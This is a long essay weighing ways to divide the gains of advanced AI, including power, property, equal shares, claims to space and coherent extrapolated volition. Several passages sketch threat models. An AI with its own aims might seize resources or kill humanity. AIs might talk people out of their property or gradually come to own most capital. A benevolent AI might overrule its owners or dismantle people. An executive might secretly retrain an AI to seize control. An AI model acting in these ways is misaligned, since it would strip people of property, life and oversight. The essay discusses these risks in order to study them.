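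Claimants can divide resources by power without fighting. Suppose two countries want the resources of the solar system. The stronger would win a war 70% of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. If both countries value resources linearly, fighting is worth 56% of the original total to the stronger and 24% to the weaker. Both would therefore gain from any peaceful deal that gave the stronger between 56% and 76%. If the weaker country then built enough weapons to make the odds even, that range would shift to 40% to 60%. Each side therefore has a reason to arm before negotiating, even though neither gains if they arm equally.

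Secure legal ownership removes much of the incentive to prepare to fight, because people get more by saving, building or buying. Some people also defend it on moral grounds while rejecting any claim based on force, such as the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people are entitled to what they acquire justly.

No one owns the resources of space, so existing property titles can't determine who gets them. Wealth would still help, because someone has to pay for the spacecraft, but if the first to arrive keep what they reach, speed would matter too. That could lead countries to race for AI and neglect safety.

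### Bad owners and bad incentives

Hubinger's first objection to dividing resources according to prior control is that it would be a moral catastrophe if the owners failed to use the resources well. His objection would stand even if the owners ended poverty, because that would take such a small share of the resources. If twenty people owned 99% of the reachable stars and wanted only comfort and privacy, they could leave almost all of those stars unused, even though the stars might have supported an immense number of good lives. Owners with linear preferences, who value each additional star as much as the last, would use everything, but possibly for something worthless or cruel.

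Markets would help only a little. An owner who had no use for a star system could sell it to someone who did, but people who don't yet exist have no money to bid with.

Alexander worries less about rich owners. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Even if a few oligarchs captured everything, he jokes, the worst case for everyone else would be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. But some powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and people who depended on such an owner might live much worse than those who depended on a kind one.

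The second objection is Hubinger's argument that people who expect shares to depend on control will seek control over AI systems before the transition and spend less on aligning them, as the executive would. Large owners have some interest in safety, since someone who expects 2% of the future loses twice as much in a disaster as someone who expects 1%. The executive had this interest too, but the chance to double her share outweighed it.

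The objection is weaker for ordinary investors. A teacher who puts her savings into a broad index fund doesn't draw safety researchers away from their work or gain control over any AI. She may make capital slightly cheaper for AI companies, but her effect is tiny. A founder who cuts safety tests short to stay ahead of a rival does much more harm. The expectation that legal ownership will decide the shares could therefore be mostly harmless when savers hold it but dangerous when people who run laboratories do.

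### The fear of a permanent underclass

Some people fear that the years before the transition are the last chance to escape a "permanent underclass" of those who enter it without capital. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of the future to accumulate capital early, get into private AI companies, and take unusually large risks, because people who are not already rich have no other hope of catching up, even though they will probably go bust. Alexander, writing about how to end up among the rich owners, prefers index funds. He thinks the gains could be so large that it would be silly to risk missing them by picking the wrong AI shares.

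It is harder to tell whether the fear changes what people do. Alexander observes that it has spread among well-off people in Silicon Valley, who worry about being merely comfortable while others become oligarchs, and he pleads with them not to spend these years chasing money because of it. His account and the young start-up worker's talk of a last chance to build wealth suggest that the expectation influences at least how some people explain their ambitions. Better evidence of changed conduct would be a finding that people who came to expect transformative AI soon then saved more, or left safety research for better-paid jobs more often, than similar people who did not expect it.

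Alexander thinks the fear is misplaced. He argues that most futures bring either extinction or abundance for everyone, and only a few end in capture by oligarchs. In those few, a person who could become rich now could also do something that later generations would remember. He compares this to Saint Veronica, who became famous for offering Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, while the richest olive merchant of the day was forgotten. This argument may persuade people who want to be remembered, but it gives people who would rather have vast wealth no reason to change their minds.

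### The case for secure property

In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib offer the fullest defence of keeping private property through the transition. They argue that markets under democratic government remain the best way to manage even a civilisation spread across many stars. They defend secure property because of how it affects people's behaviour, without claiming that the rich deserve their shares, and they expect voters to tax and redistribute.

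Owners who can keep much of the proceeds have a reason to save, invent and put resources to good use. When everyone owns something in common, each person bears only a small part of the harm from neglecting or overusing it. If it is split into billions of tiny holdings, anyone who wants to build something large must bargain with many owners, and a few can hold out for a better price. Goldstein and Salib therefore favour clear, medium-sized property rights in space, even if some of them go to whoever arrives first.

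They also don't think that the first owners must remain dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource drives up its price, which encourages others to invent substitutes. Trade can also benefit people with linear preferences, who might seem to have nothing to exchange once they have divided the universe. If one civilisation is better at propulsion and another at building computers, specialising lets them reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carries those galaxies out of reach.

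These points support private ownership better than they support the hope that wealth will spread. If the owner of a star system sells it at a fair price, the system passes to someone who values it more, but the seller's wealth is unchanged. The old industrial fortunes became less dominant partly because new people founded new companies, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. Trammell and Patel expect competition from new founders to disappear when the entrepreneurs are machines that rich people own and pass to their heirs. Most of any reduction in inequality would then have to come from redistribution.

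That would be costly, because when capital alone produces growth, anything that reduces saving reduces the growth rate. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. If owners reinvest everything, the economy grows about 9,100-fold in 50 years. If a tax leads them to reinvest only half, it grows about 117-fold. Trammell and Patel accept some loss of growth because they see a steep tax on capital as essentially the only way to limit inequality. They also note that governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work and enterprise.

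The tax would also be difficult to collect. Robot factories that need no local workers can be built almost anywhere, and when capital grows quickly, owners can relocate most of it by building their next factories elsewhere. If capital earns 100% a year and investors send all their new money to the country with the lower tax, that country's share of their capital rises from half to two thirds within a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to impose the tax together, though they admit that agreement will be hard to reach.

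Albrecht objects that such a tax could hurt the people it is meant to help if it came too early. While labour still matters, workers earn more when they have more machines to work with, so a tax that discouraged investment would lower their wages. This is a strong reason to be careful about taxing capital during the transition, but it becomes weaker as labour's share of income shrinks.

Secure property may also prevent a violent struggle over expropriation. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite faces a poor majority that can sometimes revolt. The elite could promise high taxes on itself while the threat is serious, but the majority expects it to cancel them once the danger passes, and so revolts anyway. Giving everyone the vote makes the promise credible, because the majority will still set the tax when it can no longer revolt. This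 political answer to time inconsistency lets the rich keep much of their wealth and gives the poor a lasting share of it.

Goldstein and Salib think institutions of this kind explain why Marx was wrong about industrial society. He expected wages to fall and wealth to pile up until capitalism collapsed. Instead, the liberal countries that industrialised first built welfare states, and Goldstein and Salib point out that wages are now far higher than in his day and inequality is lower. This history is encouraging about markets and voting, but those countries changed while factories needed workers and armies needed soldiers. It can't show that markets and voting would work as well once governments no longer needed people for either role.

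### Whether ownership would survive

Owners can benefit from their property only as long as someone with enough power enforces their right to it. The Aztecs had gold until better-armed Spaniards took it. A superintelligence with aims of its own would have little reason to give people galaxies because they owned shares, and it might not leave anyone alive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume the universe will continue to support humanity.

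An AI that fully obeyed property law might still persuade people to sign away everything they own. If there were many AIs, they might respect each other's property because fighting would do them too much harm. But they would gain nothing by respecting the property of humans too weak to threaten them.

People might also lose their property gradually. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, who helped write the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects AIs to end up owning most capital. The commenter argues that rapid change would create new kinds of capital that AIs would understand better than human investors and that index funds would fail to capture, so the human share would fall towards zero. This would also undermine the premise that everyone earns the same return, because the best investors would keep the profits for themselves.

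A thoroughly benevolent AI might not preserve ownership either, since it would have no obvious reason to honour the distribution that existed when it arrived. Alexander doubts that anyone will build an AI that overrules its owners for the common good. Companies and governments each want AI to obey them, and people may reasonably want to be able to switch it off if its moral judgment turns out to be bad.

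If AI systems follow instructions and the law, much of the present order could survive. Rich people and officials would want to preserve it, and there might be little time to design a replacement. A chief executive who wanted to seize everything would need skilled engineers to retrain the company's AI in secret, and he would risk prison even though he was already going to be extremely rich. A whole company favouring itself over the rest of the world is easier to imagine, since fewer insiders would have a reason to object.

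Governments might then enforce property rights but tax property heavily. Alexander thinks this is fairly likely if several companies and states hold each other in check, so that no one can overthrow the government. Voters who tolerate large fortunes today because they think growth requires them might lose patience with immortal plutocrats who do no work. Goldstein and Salib likewise argue that if one company owned all the AI labour, a democratic majority could easily vote to take its profits.

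The commenter objects that AI would weaken every source of popular power at once, because states would no longer depend on human officials, soldiers or workers. Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some leverage because they could still cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. The commenter replies that such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten machines, and that a state that feared them would have a reason to keep its population small and closely controlled.

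Division by existing ownership therefore happens only if AI systems and governments respect existing property rights but redistribute little wealth. This may be unlikely, but as in the executive's case, even a small chance of it can lead selfish people to pursue wealth or control, unless different conduct would benefit them in other likely futures.

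## Equal shares for the people alive at the transition

Equal shares for everyone alive at the transition would remove the executive's incentive to seize control of AI systems. But the rule would add little incentive to do good, since a safety researcher would get the same share as everyone else.

The rule also does not specify what people would get equal shares of. A government could pay everyone the same income, give everyone the same amount of capital, hold capital for them in a public fund, or hand out equal claims to the resources of space. The choice affects how much control people have and whether they can sell what they receive.

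### Income or capital

In their essay on controlling capital after AGI, Trammell and Ho compare ways a government could hand out money, focusing on how much control each scheme gives people over the capital that produces their income. They set aside how the government would raise the money.

| Scheme | What each person receives | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | Its existing owners, subject to law and taxes |
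| Basic services | Free food, housing and other necessities | Its existing owners, subject to law and taxes |
| Public fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | The state, as a shareholder |
| Basic capital | Shares and the dividends on them | Each person, as a shareholder |
| Basic capital with off switches | Shares, and a device that shuts down particular machines | Each person, directly |

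These schemes can pay out the same amount. Suppose AI companies earn profits of $100,000 a year for each citizen of a country, and the government wants every citizen to receive half of that. It could tax the profits at 50% and pay each citizen $50,000 a year, or it could give citizens half of the companies' shares. If the companies later moved abroad, the government might lose its tax revenue, but the citizens would still own their shares and receive the dividends. A public fund that held the shares for them would also keep receiving dividends.

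Shares can also carry votes on how a company behaves, but millions of small shareholders may find it hard to act together. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than owning shares individually would.

The main worry about cash is that a state might stop paying people whose work it no longer needs, since they could no longer pressure it by striking. Off switches would give people a similar power by letting them shut down their machines. Trammell and Ho offer this scheme mainly to show how far control could go, and they admit that it could be immensely risky. An owner who could shut down part of a power grid could use the switch for blackmail as well as protest.

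They also warn against being too fatalistic about cash payments. Nearly every rich country already makes large payments to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour it doesn't consider valuable. This shows that such payments can last for decades, but most of the taxpayers who support them expect to grow old themselves and have parents who are already old. It is less clear that a few owners of robots would support billions of strangers.

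Even if owning capital is safer than relying on government payments, people who received cash could buy shares with it. Trammell and Ho give three reasons a government might hand out capital instead of cash. People who are used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. Large funds can invest more cheaply and buy into private companies that small savers can't reach. And if a few people owned most of the capital, they might use it to dominate everyone else, for example with self-replicating drones, so each person who keeps some capital helps protect others. Someone deciding whether to sell is likely to ignore that benefit, which is an argument for limiting sales.

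### The citizen's dividend in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines a cash income with claims to space. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's data centres and delay superintelligence until 2040. Until then, they use AI systems about as capable as the most gifted people.

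Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises its economic part in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Once AI can do most office jobs, voters adopt a "citizen's dividend", an equal yearly payment to each person. It starts at $25,000 in 2033 and rises 64-fold to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices.

The scenario ties the dividend to the supply of compute because the prices of most other goods collapse. If most income goes to the owners of compute, as Restrepo expects, this link would also let everyone else's income keep pace. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, and the average person's real wealth grows by about as much, partly because of the dividend.

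It is less clear whether people everywhere would receive equal amounts. Other countries get access to the AI systems and a share of the new wealth if they follow the rules, but those shares would not necessarily give everyone the same income.

Alexander calls the dividend very easy to afford, which is plausible if the economy grows as fast as the scenario assumes. The scenario doesn't establish that voters would adopt the dividend, because it assumes that America makes only good decisions. In the scenario, this happens because voters and politicians come to rely on trustworthy AI forecasters, which convince them that such policies will work. The dividend also leaves existing fortunes in place, and their owners could later use them to buy other people's claims to space.

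### Equal claims to space

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, propose giving people capital without taking it from anyone. They revive "Inheritance Day", an idea the engineer Eric Drexler published in 1986. On a chosen day, every living person would receive an equal share of the universe's unclaimed resources. The distribution would happen only once, and people could keep, sell or bequeath their shares.

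They argue that once human work had lost its value, people without capital would have nothing to trade, so businesses would have little reason to serve them. A government could give these people some of the capital that others already own, but the owners would resist. Distributing the resources of space would meet less resistance because most of them have no owners.

People have often acquired unclaimed land by homesteading, which means occupying and developing it. Peterson and colleagues object that homesteading wastes effort on getting there first. If two rivals each spend 30 units on faster spacecraft to claim a star worth 100 units, one of them gets the star, but their combined net gain is only 40 units. If one already held a secure title, neither would need to race. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes an extreme case in which racers burn much of a star's energy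 to push their probes closer to the speed of light, though it is uncertain whether this is possible.

Current law does not provide for such titles. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon or other bodies in space. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes the later Moon Agreement, which treats the Moon as a heritage of all humanity and calls for an international body to share the Moon's resources among all countries. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it. Dividing resources equally among countries could also give people very unequal shares. If Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, received as much as India, each Tuvaluan would get more than 100,000 times as much as each Indian.

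Equal shares could be enormous. Peterson and colleagues quote an estimate by the investor Jaan Tallinn that a single galaxy would provide 50 star systems for every person alive. Billions of galaxies may be within reach, so dividing them equally might give each person about one galaxy.

But galaxies differ in size and distance, and people may want different things from them. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses, since neither will prefer the other's piece. In 2016, the computer scientists Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found a method that gives the same guarantee to any number of people, but their upper limit on the number of steps is astronomically large even for a small group. Peterson and colleagues regard the division of space as an unsolved problem.

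They suggest Poland's privatisation of state companies as one model. The government put many of the companies' shares into competing investment funds and gave 27 million people vouchers for a stake in the funds, so nobody had to guess which company would succeed. A similar fund for space could give each person a small part of every galaxy. This would be fairer than handing out galaxies by lottery, but the fund's managers would have a lot of power over how people used the galaxies.

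### AI 2040's plan for dividing space

The AI Futures Project put its own plan for space in an Epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement. According to Alexander, the group feared putting off policymakers in Washington by discussing which kind of auction should allocate galaxies. The group expects superintelligent AI to settle most such questions and offers the details to show what a good answer might look like.

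The Epilogue gives people in general claims to space resources, which they can exchange for assets on Earth. Some people buy up others' galaxies, so the distribution of wealth before AGI carries over into permanent ownership of space. Those who end up with little are far poorer than the largest owners, though still rich by 2026 standards. The Epilogue treats this inequality as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise excellent outcome.

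The Supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, though it calls even that somewhat paternalistic. It also suggests distributing 10% of the resources at once, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium, and so on. A tenth would go to people who had behaved altruistically, which raises the problem of how to measure altruism. Universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, would apply everywhere.

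These claims would be worth little without enforcement. Forethought notes that if an aggressor conquered a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. The Supplement therefore suggests that every probe sent to settle another star system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing other people's resources. In Forethought's version, this system would stay more powerful than anything else in the colony and block the launch of any probe that lacked a copy of it.

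The nightwatchman would protect small and large owners equally well, but everyone would depend on copies of the same guard, and a flaw shared by all the copies could threaten every settled system at once. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

### Whether people should be able to sell their claims

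In 1992 the Russian government tried something similar to tradeable claims by giving citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a small number of owners controlled much of Russian industry. Few of the sellers had any experience of shares, and high inflation made immediate cash attractive. Most people with a tradeable claim to a galaxy would know even less about its value than those sellers knew about the value of their vouchers.

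Letting people sell their shares also brings back part of the incentive that equal shares were meant to remove. Suppose everyone receives one galaxy and many people would sell theirs for $10 million. Someone who enters the transition with $50 billion could buy 5,000 galaxies. Every extra $10 million that a founder made beforehand, perhaps by cutting safety tests short, would buy her another galaxy, which it couldn't do if nobody were allowed to sell.

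One way to prevent this is to make the claims inalienable, so that their owners can't transfer them. The ban would also have to cover thousand-year leases and loans secured on a claim, since either could have the same effect as a sale. American law already generally prevents people from signing over Social Security benefits and most pension rights to others. Many countries also ban the sale of organs, and people can't legally sell themselves into slavery.

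Inalienable claims would matter most if people could use resources to live longer. Beyond a certain size, a larger house doesn't make its owner much happier, but a person whose mind ran on a computer might use each added unit of energy to extend her life. The owner of 1,000 galaxies could then live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. Someone who valued every added year equally would regret selling her galaxy for money she couldn't turn back into energy, while someone content with a few billion years could sell most of hers and lose little she cared about.

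The case for allowing sales rests on the gains from trade. Peterson and colleagues cite the economist Ronald Coase's theorem that if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade will put resources to efficient use whoever owned them first. For instance, a woman with no plans for her galaxy might accept $10 million for it, while a group that wants to build a new society there would pay $50 million. A sale at $30 million would leave each side $20 million better off by its own valuation, and a ban would prevent both gains. But the theorem doesn't imply that the result will be equal, and bargaining among billions of owners would have costs.

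Timing is another reason to allow sales. A claim to a distant galaxy won't provide income in the year after someone loses her job to AI, so she will need another source unless she can sell the claim or borrow against it. Peterson and colleagues want people to have claims so that they have something to trade. They add that a government could both distribute space and pay a basic income. If that income were large enough, nobody would need to sell a galaxy to buy food, and a ban on sales would do less harm.

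A ban need not leave galaxies idle either. An owner could hire others to mine her galaxy and send the output to Earth. Owners who wanted to live near their friends could swap claims of equal value, though a court would have to make sure no one was secretly paying for a better claim.

It is unclear how many people would sell. At $10 million each, ten billion galaxies would cost $100 quadrillion, roughly 200 times the wealth of all the world's households today. If owners held out for a price like that, many would keep their galaxies, because even very rich buyers could afford only some of them. If owners sold as cheaply as many Russians did, a few very rich people could buy nearly all the galaxies. The outcome would depend on how badly people needed money and how well they understood what they were selling. Good AI advisers could help people understand this if they listened.

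Peterson and colleagues favour a compromise that would let people trade some of their resources immediately and hold most of the rest in trust, as rich parents do for young children. If the trust released 2% a year, a person who foolishly sold everything she received in the first ten years would still have 80% to come. This works only if she can't borrow against future releases. Trammell and Ho mention a similar restriction on borrowing against a future basic income.

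### Leaving some resources for later

A trust delays when people receive their shares but settles from the start who will receive them. A society could instead leave most resources unowned until later, as in the Supplement's rounds of 10%. It could also divide space by distance, allocating everything within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later vote or contest. The first shell contains something like ten million stars, about one for every 800 people, so almost everything would remain unallocated.

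The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach every year, but a century's delay would lose only about one part in 50 million of what people could otherwise reach. However, if the gap before each new round kept growing tenfold, the tenth round would come after about ten billion years. By then most of those galaxies would be out of reach, and later owners could have their resources only if someone had already collected them.

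The main advantage of later rounds is that people can correct mistakes. If the first round leaves a few buyers with nearly everything, the next can use different rules. It can also include people born after the first. Someone who expects further rounds also has less reason to treat the transition as her last chance to get rich.

But the people who did best in the first round might use what they gained to win the next. They could enhance their own abilities, influence the vote or settle near the next shell before it opened. Later generations could adjust for these advantages, but only if the early winners hadn't become powerful enough to stop them.

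### People who are not yet born

Hubinger thinks equal shares would also lead to a moral catastrophe, because they would make the people now alive oligarchs over everyone who comes later. If 8 billion people owned everything and the population later grew to 8 trillion, the original owners would be one person in a thousand. The rest would depend on gifts, inheritances or whatever work the owners offered them.

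Drexler's answer was to let people provide for their descendants from their own vast shares. He argued that this would reward frugal people and allow different groups to pursue different futures. But each child would depend on the generosity of whoever created it. A law could require anyone who creates a person to give that person a minimum endowment, which would prevent destitution but let the first owners control the rest.

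Some defenders of equal shares think it is acceptable to favour people who already exist. They argue that it makes sense for people to spend their resources on what they value. Someone who wants the universe to hold as many happy lives as possible can spend her own share on that. If she tries to make others contribute, they have reason to stop cooperating with her and promote their own aims at her expense.

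Hubinger's side can reply that people who didn't know when they would be born would never agree to give everything to the earliest generation. The defenders see no reason to argue as if they didn't know. They also see no need to decide now, because they expect a superintelligence acting for each owner to find any sound argument for sharing with later people, but this assumes that owners would listen. The appeal to cooperation also gives future people little protection, since people who don't exist yet can't retaliate against bad treatment.

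Hubinger also fears that equal shares would lock in present values. Someone who owned a galaxy could instruct her AI to keep her and everyone else there faithful to her current beliefs. If neighbours competed to show their devotion, the practice could spread without anyone planning it. Bans on torture and slavery would prevent the worst results, but a galaxy run on narrow or mistaken ideals might still be far less valuable than it could be.

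On the other hand, equal shares would let groups with opposed ideals live apart, and the most likely alternative may be a struggle to impose one set of ideals everywhere. Countries have often done better by tolerating different religions than by fighting over them. Few beliefs have survived unchanged for thousands of years, which gives some hope that dogmatic settlers would change too, though less if AI can stop beliefs from changing.

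### Multiplying claimants

Hubinger also objects that equal shares would reward people for spreading their ideals and for creating more people who share them. If every person gets a galaxy, a movement can gain another galaxy when its members have a child or win a convert.

Births would change a group's share of the population only slowly. Suppose a movement makes up 1% of humanity and grows by 3% a year while everyone else grows by 1%. It would make up about 1.2% of the population after ten years and about 7% after a century. Those who think the transition is near therefore doubt that this problem matters much. A movement can grow far faster through persuasion, but a convert who receives a galaxy decides for herself how to use it and may change her mind.

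Copying could be much faster than either. Nobody can copy a human mind today, but a company can run a million copies of an AI system if it has enough computers. If such systems counted as people, or if human minds could also run on computers, one claimant could soon become many. The table shows what would happen if 100 people had equal claims on 1,000 star systems.

| | Number of claimants | Systems per claimant | Systems for one person and all her copies |
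|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes copies | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| She alone makes 900 copies | 1,000 | 1 | 901 |
| All 100 people make 900 copies each | 90,100 | about 0.011 | 10 |

If she alone makes copies, she and her copies take about 90% of the systems, and each of the other 99 people loses nine tenths of their share. Everyone therefore has a reason to copy themselves before the count. If they all do so, no one's group gains anything, and they have spent resources on minds created only to collect shares. Each mind also gets only a tiny fraction of what one person would have received.

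A law could treat a person and her copies as a single claimant, so that they shared 10 systems no matter how many copies there were. But copies who lived separately for a century might have become different people, with a good case for shares of their own. A person could also evade the law by creating new minds that weren't copies but shared all her aims. To prevent this, a government would have to judge whether parents or programmers had shaped a mind too closely to their own wishes, and it might violate people's rights in the attempt.

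A dividend that counted every new mind would renew the incentive to make copies each year. If the dividend were $1.6 million and a copy cost $100,000 a year to run, each additional copy would net $1.5 million a year. Peterson and colleagues see a milder form of this problem in ordinary redistribution, which can appear to reward high birth rates. This problem is one reason they prefer to distribute space only once.

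Counting only the people alive on a fixed day would remove the reward for making copies afterwards. If that day had already passed when the government announced the plan, nobody could make copies to prepare for it. But this rule would also exclude everyone born later. To include them in later rounds, a society would have to decide which new minds count as people with claims of their own.

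## Division by impartial value or by humanity's considered wishes

A society could avoid deciding which new minds have claims by giving nobody a share of their own. Hubinger's rule of impartial value does this by sending resources wherever they do the most good. He equates this rule with doing what humanity would want after careful reflection, but the two can lead to different results.

Suppose a star's energy could support either 10 billion people much like us or 10 trillion simpler minds in constant bliss. If total happiness is what matters, dividing by impartial value would give the star to the blissful minds. Dividing by humanity's considered wishes would do so only if people wanted that after thinking it through. It would also permit something cruel if people still wanted it after reflection, which division by impartial value would not.

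An AI must also know what is good to follow impartial value, whereas to follow humanity's considered wishes it must predict what people would conclude. That is still very hard, but it is at least a question about people.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known version of the idea of following humanity's considered wishes. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, though it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

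Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would want if we knew more, thought better, were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown further together. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely hopes to outgrow hatred, an AI following his extrapolated volition would not help him do it.

The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of a preference to count as well as the number of people who held it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says that the AI should stop a rogue AI from killing people, because nearly everyone would agree on that, but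 should leave pizza toppings alone, because people might never agree about them.

Yudkowsky intended this procedure as a starting point that could replace itself with whatever system people would prefer, including equal shares. It doesn't specify who gets which galaxy. He guessed that it would give humanity emergency help and a few background rules, and that people would later vote on things directly.

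He thought it would be a mistake to start by giving each individual control, because a society can move from collective to individual control but may be unable to move back. If an AI gave everyone a galaxy on the first day and this turned out badly, each owner could refuse to give theirs back. An AI that began by following humanity's joint wishes could still hand out the galaxies a year later.

Nobody knows whether people's extrapolated wishes would agree about much. If they didn't, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stop safely instead of guessing. He also warned readers that the essay was out of date two days after he wrote it. Arbital advises against trying anything so complicated with the first very advanced AI.

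### Why everyone's wishes would count

Yudkowsky thought AI programmers were ordinary people who deserved no larger say than anyone else. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. If the first superintelligence will carry out its builders' wishes, everyone with different wishes has a reason to build one sooner or to sabotage theirs. Which group finishes first matters much less if every capable group would consult all of humanity. This is an argument from prior incentives, because it justifies a future rule by the rule's effect on what people do now.

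He illustrates it by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build a superintelligence and are wise enough to fear making a terrible mistake. It would be useless for an American atheist to tell them to adopt his values, or for them to tell him to follow the Qur'an. But each side could advise the other to distrust its present opinions, work out what it would think if it knew more, and include everyone else. Arbital compares the two sides to scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. Such an agreement is easiest to reach before anyone knows the result.

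The argument is likely to persuade only people who doubt their own values and would rather not fight. A builder who is certain of her values and expects to finish first has little reason to consult anyone. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether even the cautious projects would find they had nothing to fight over.

A commenter on Arbital's page objects that equal weights might provoke the conflict they are meant to prevent. An investor with as much influence over the future as a million ordinary people would keep only a millionth of it if everyone counted equally. Researchers and regulators would also lose much of their influence, and they are among the people best placed to obstruct the plan. The commenter argues that if the aim is peace, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to break away. But that would bring back much of the rule of prior control, along with the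 incentive to gain power before the weights are set.

The wish to avoid a fight also doesn't explain why powerless people should count. Arbital leaves out animals and the dead partly because they can't protest or withdraw their support. Babies and members of uncontacted tribes can't either, yet Arbital includes them because ignoring them would be unkind, their relatives might object, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary. The first of these reasons is moral, and the incentive argument can't replace it.

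Counting everyone could also turn out badly. Yudkowsky worried that 80% of people might prove selfish even after reflection, and might vote to exclude the other 20% or to let anyone with enough computing power create minds and torture them. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for consulting a chosen group instead. That might lead to kinder decisions, but it would give people a reason to fight over who belonged to the group. Yudkowsky thought that programmers who selected people by their own standard of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy.

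Arbital suggests a compromise in which the AI would first work out what humanity as a whole would want, then whether the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, would accept the result on reflection. They could reject it but not amend it. After a rejection, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. A second rejection would shut the AI down. Contributors would get a veto but no larger share of the resources, so people would have some reason to seek control of the project, though much less than if control brought ownership.

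### Whether impartial value gives people a reason to resist

Hubinger claims that dividing the gains by impartial value creates neither bad incentives nor good ones. This is true of a selfish person who expects to receive the same whatever she does and whoever builds the AI. But someone who already wants as much good as possible has a strong reason to work on safety, because a successful transition would give her nearly everything she wants.

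A commenter on Hubinger's post replies that the rule could also create bad incentives. An AI with no special regard for existing people might conclude that the matter and energy keeping them alive would do more good as part of happier minds. It might instead try to improve people gradually, but the commenter suspects that this would be less efficient than recycling them. Anyone who expects to be recycled has a reason to stop such an AI from being built, or at least to enjoy life while they can.

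The fear needn't be strong to change what people do. Suppose the executive from the earlier examples has satiable preferences and would have 99% of what she wants if she survived. If she works on safety, there is an 81% chance that the AI is aligned, but she thinks an aligned AI pursuing impartial value would have a 30% chance of dismantling her. Safety work is then worth 0.81 × 0.70 × 0.99, or about 0.56, to her. Seizing control and making the AI obey her would remove that danger. Even if this cut the chance of alignment to 60%, it would be worth 0.60 × 0.99, or about 0.59. Without the fear, safety work would be worth about 0.80, and she would have no reason to take such a risk.

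People may also fight over what "good" means. Someone who thinks the best future is full of worship won't welcome an AI whose builders think the best future is full of pleasure, however impartially the AI distributes pleasure. Consulting humanity's considered wishes reduces this problem because the builders don't have to choose a theory of the good. It should also reduce the fear of being dismantled, since most people would presumably still want to live after reflection, but it doesn't guarantee a minority's survival.

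Hubinger acknowledges that it might be difficult to get living people to agree to division by impartial value. But providing for them would take very few resources. A million watts for each of 8 billion people is about one part in 48 billion of the Sun's output. An AI project that refused to promise even this would gain almost nothing and give everyone a reason to oppose it.

But once opposition was impossible, an AI that cared only about doing the most good from then on might take back even that small part. People would have more reason to trust the protection if it were one of the AI's own aims.

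### What a small reserved share could achieve

The philosophers and policy researchers Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, avoid choosing one theory of justice. They examine how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's views about distribution, whatever those views were before. They propose three criteria for a good allocation:

- Universal benefit means that everyone exposed to the risks of the transition receives some of its gains.
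- Epsilon-magnanimity means that a tiny fraction of all resources goes to meeting a wide range of wants that it can satisfy. Mathematicians use the letter epsilon for a very small quantity.
- Continuity means that the transition keeps enough order for people to rely on agreements, and avoids needlessly concentrating wealth or reshuffling who has it.

Their case for universal benefit starts with a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might kill everyone, its builders are risking her life without her consent. They couldn't compensate her after a disaster, because she would be dead, so fairness requires them to give her part of the gains if things go well.

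Continuity gives some protection to existing owners but also counts against letting a few of them take everything. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that most people would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. Since nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, people with this preference would benefit from agreeing to share the gains, much as they do from insurance.

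Epsilon-magnanimity depends on how rich the world becomes. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5% of output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. For 7.6 billion people, this would cost $304 trillion, so world output would have to be about $6 quadrillion, which is 75 times its 2017 level, or a little over six doublings. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks advanced machine intelligence could double output every year or even every month.

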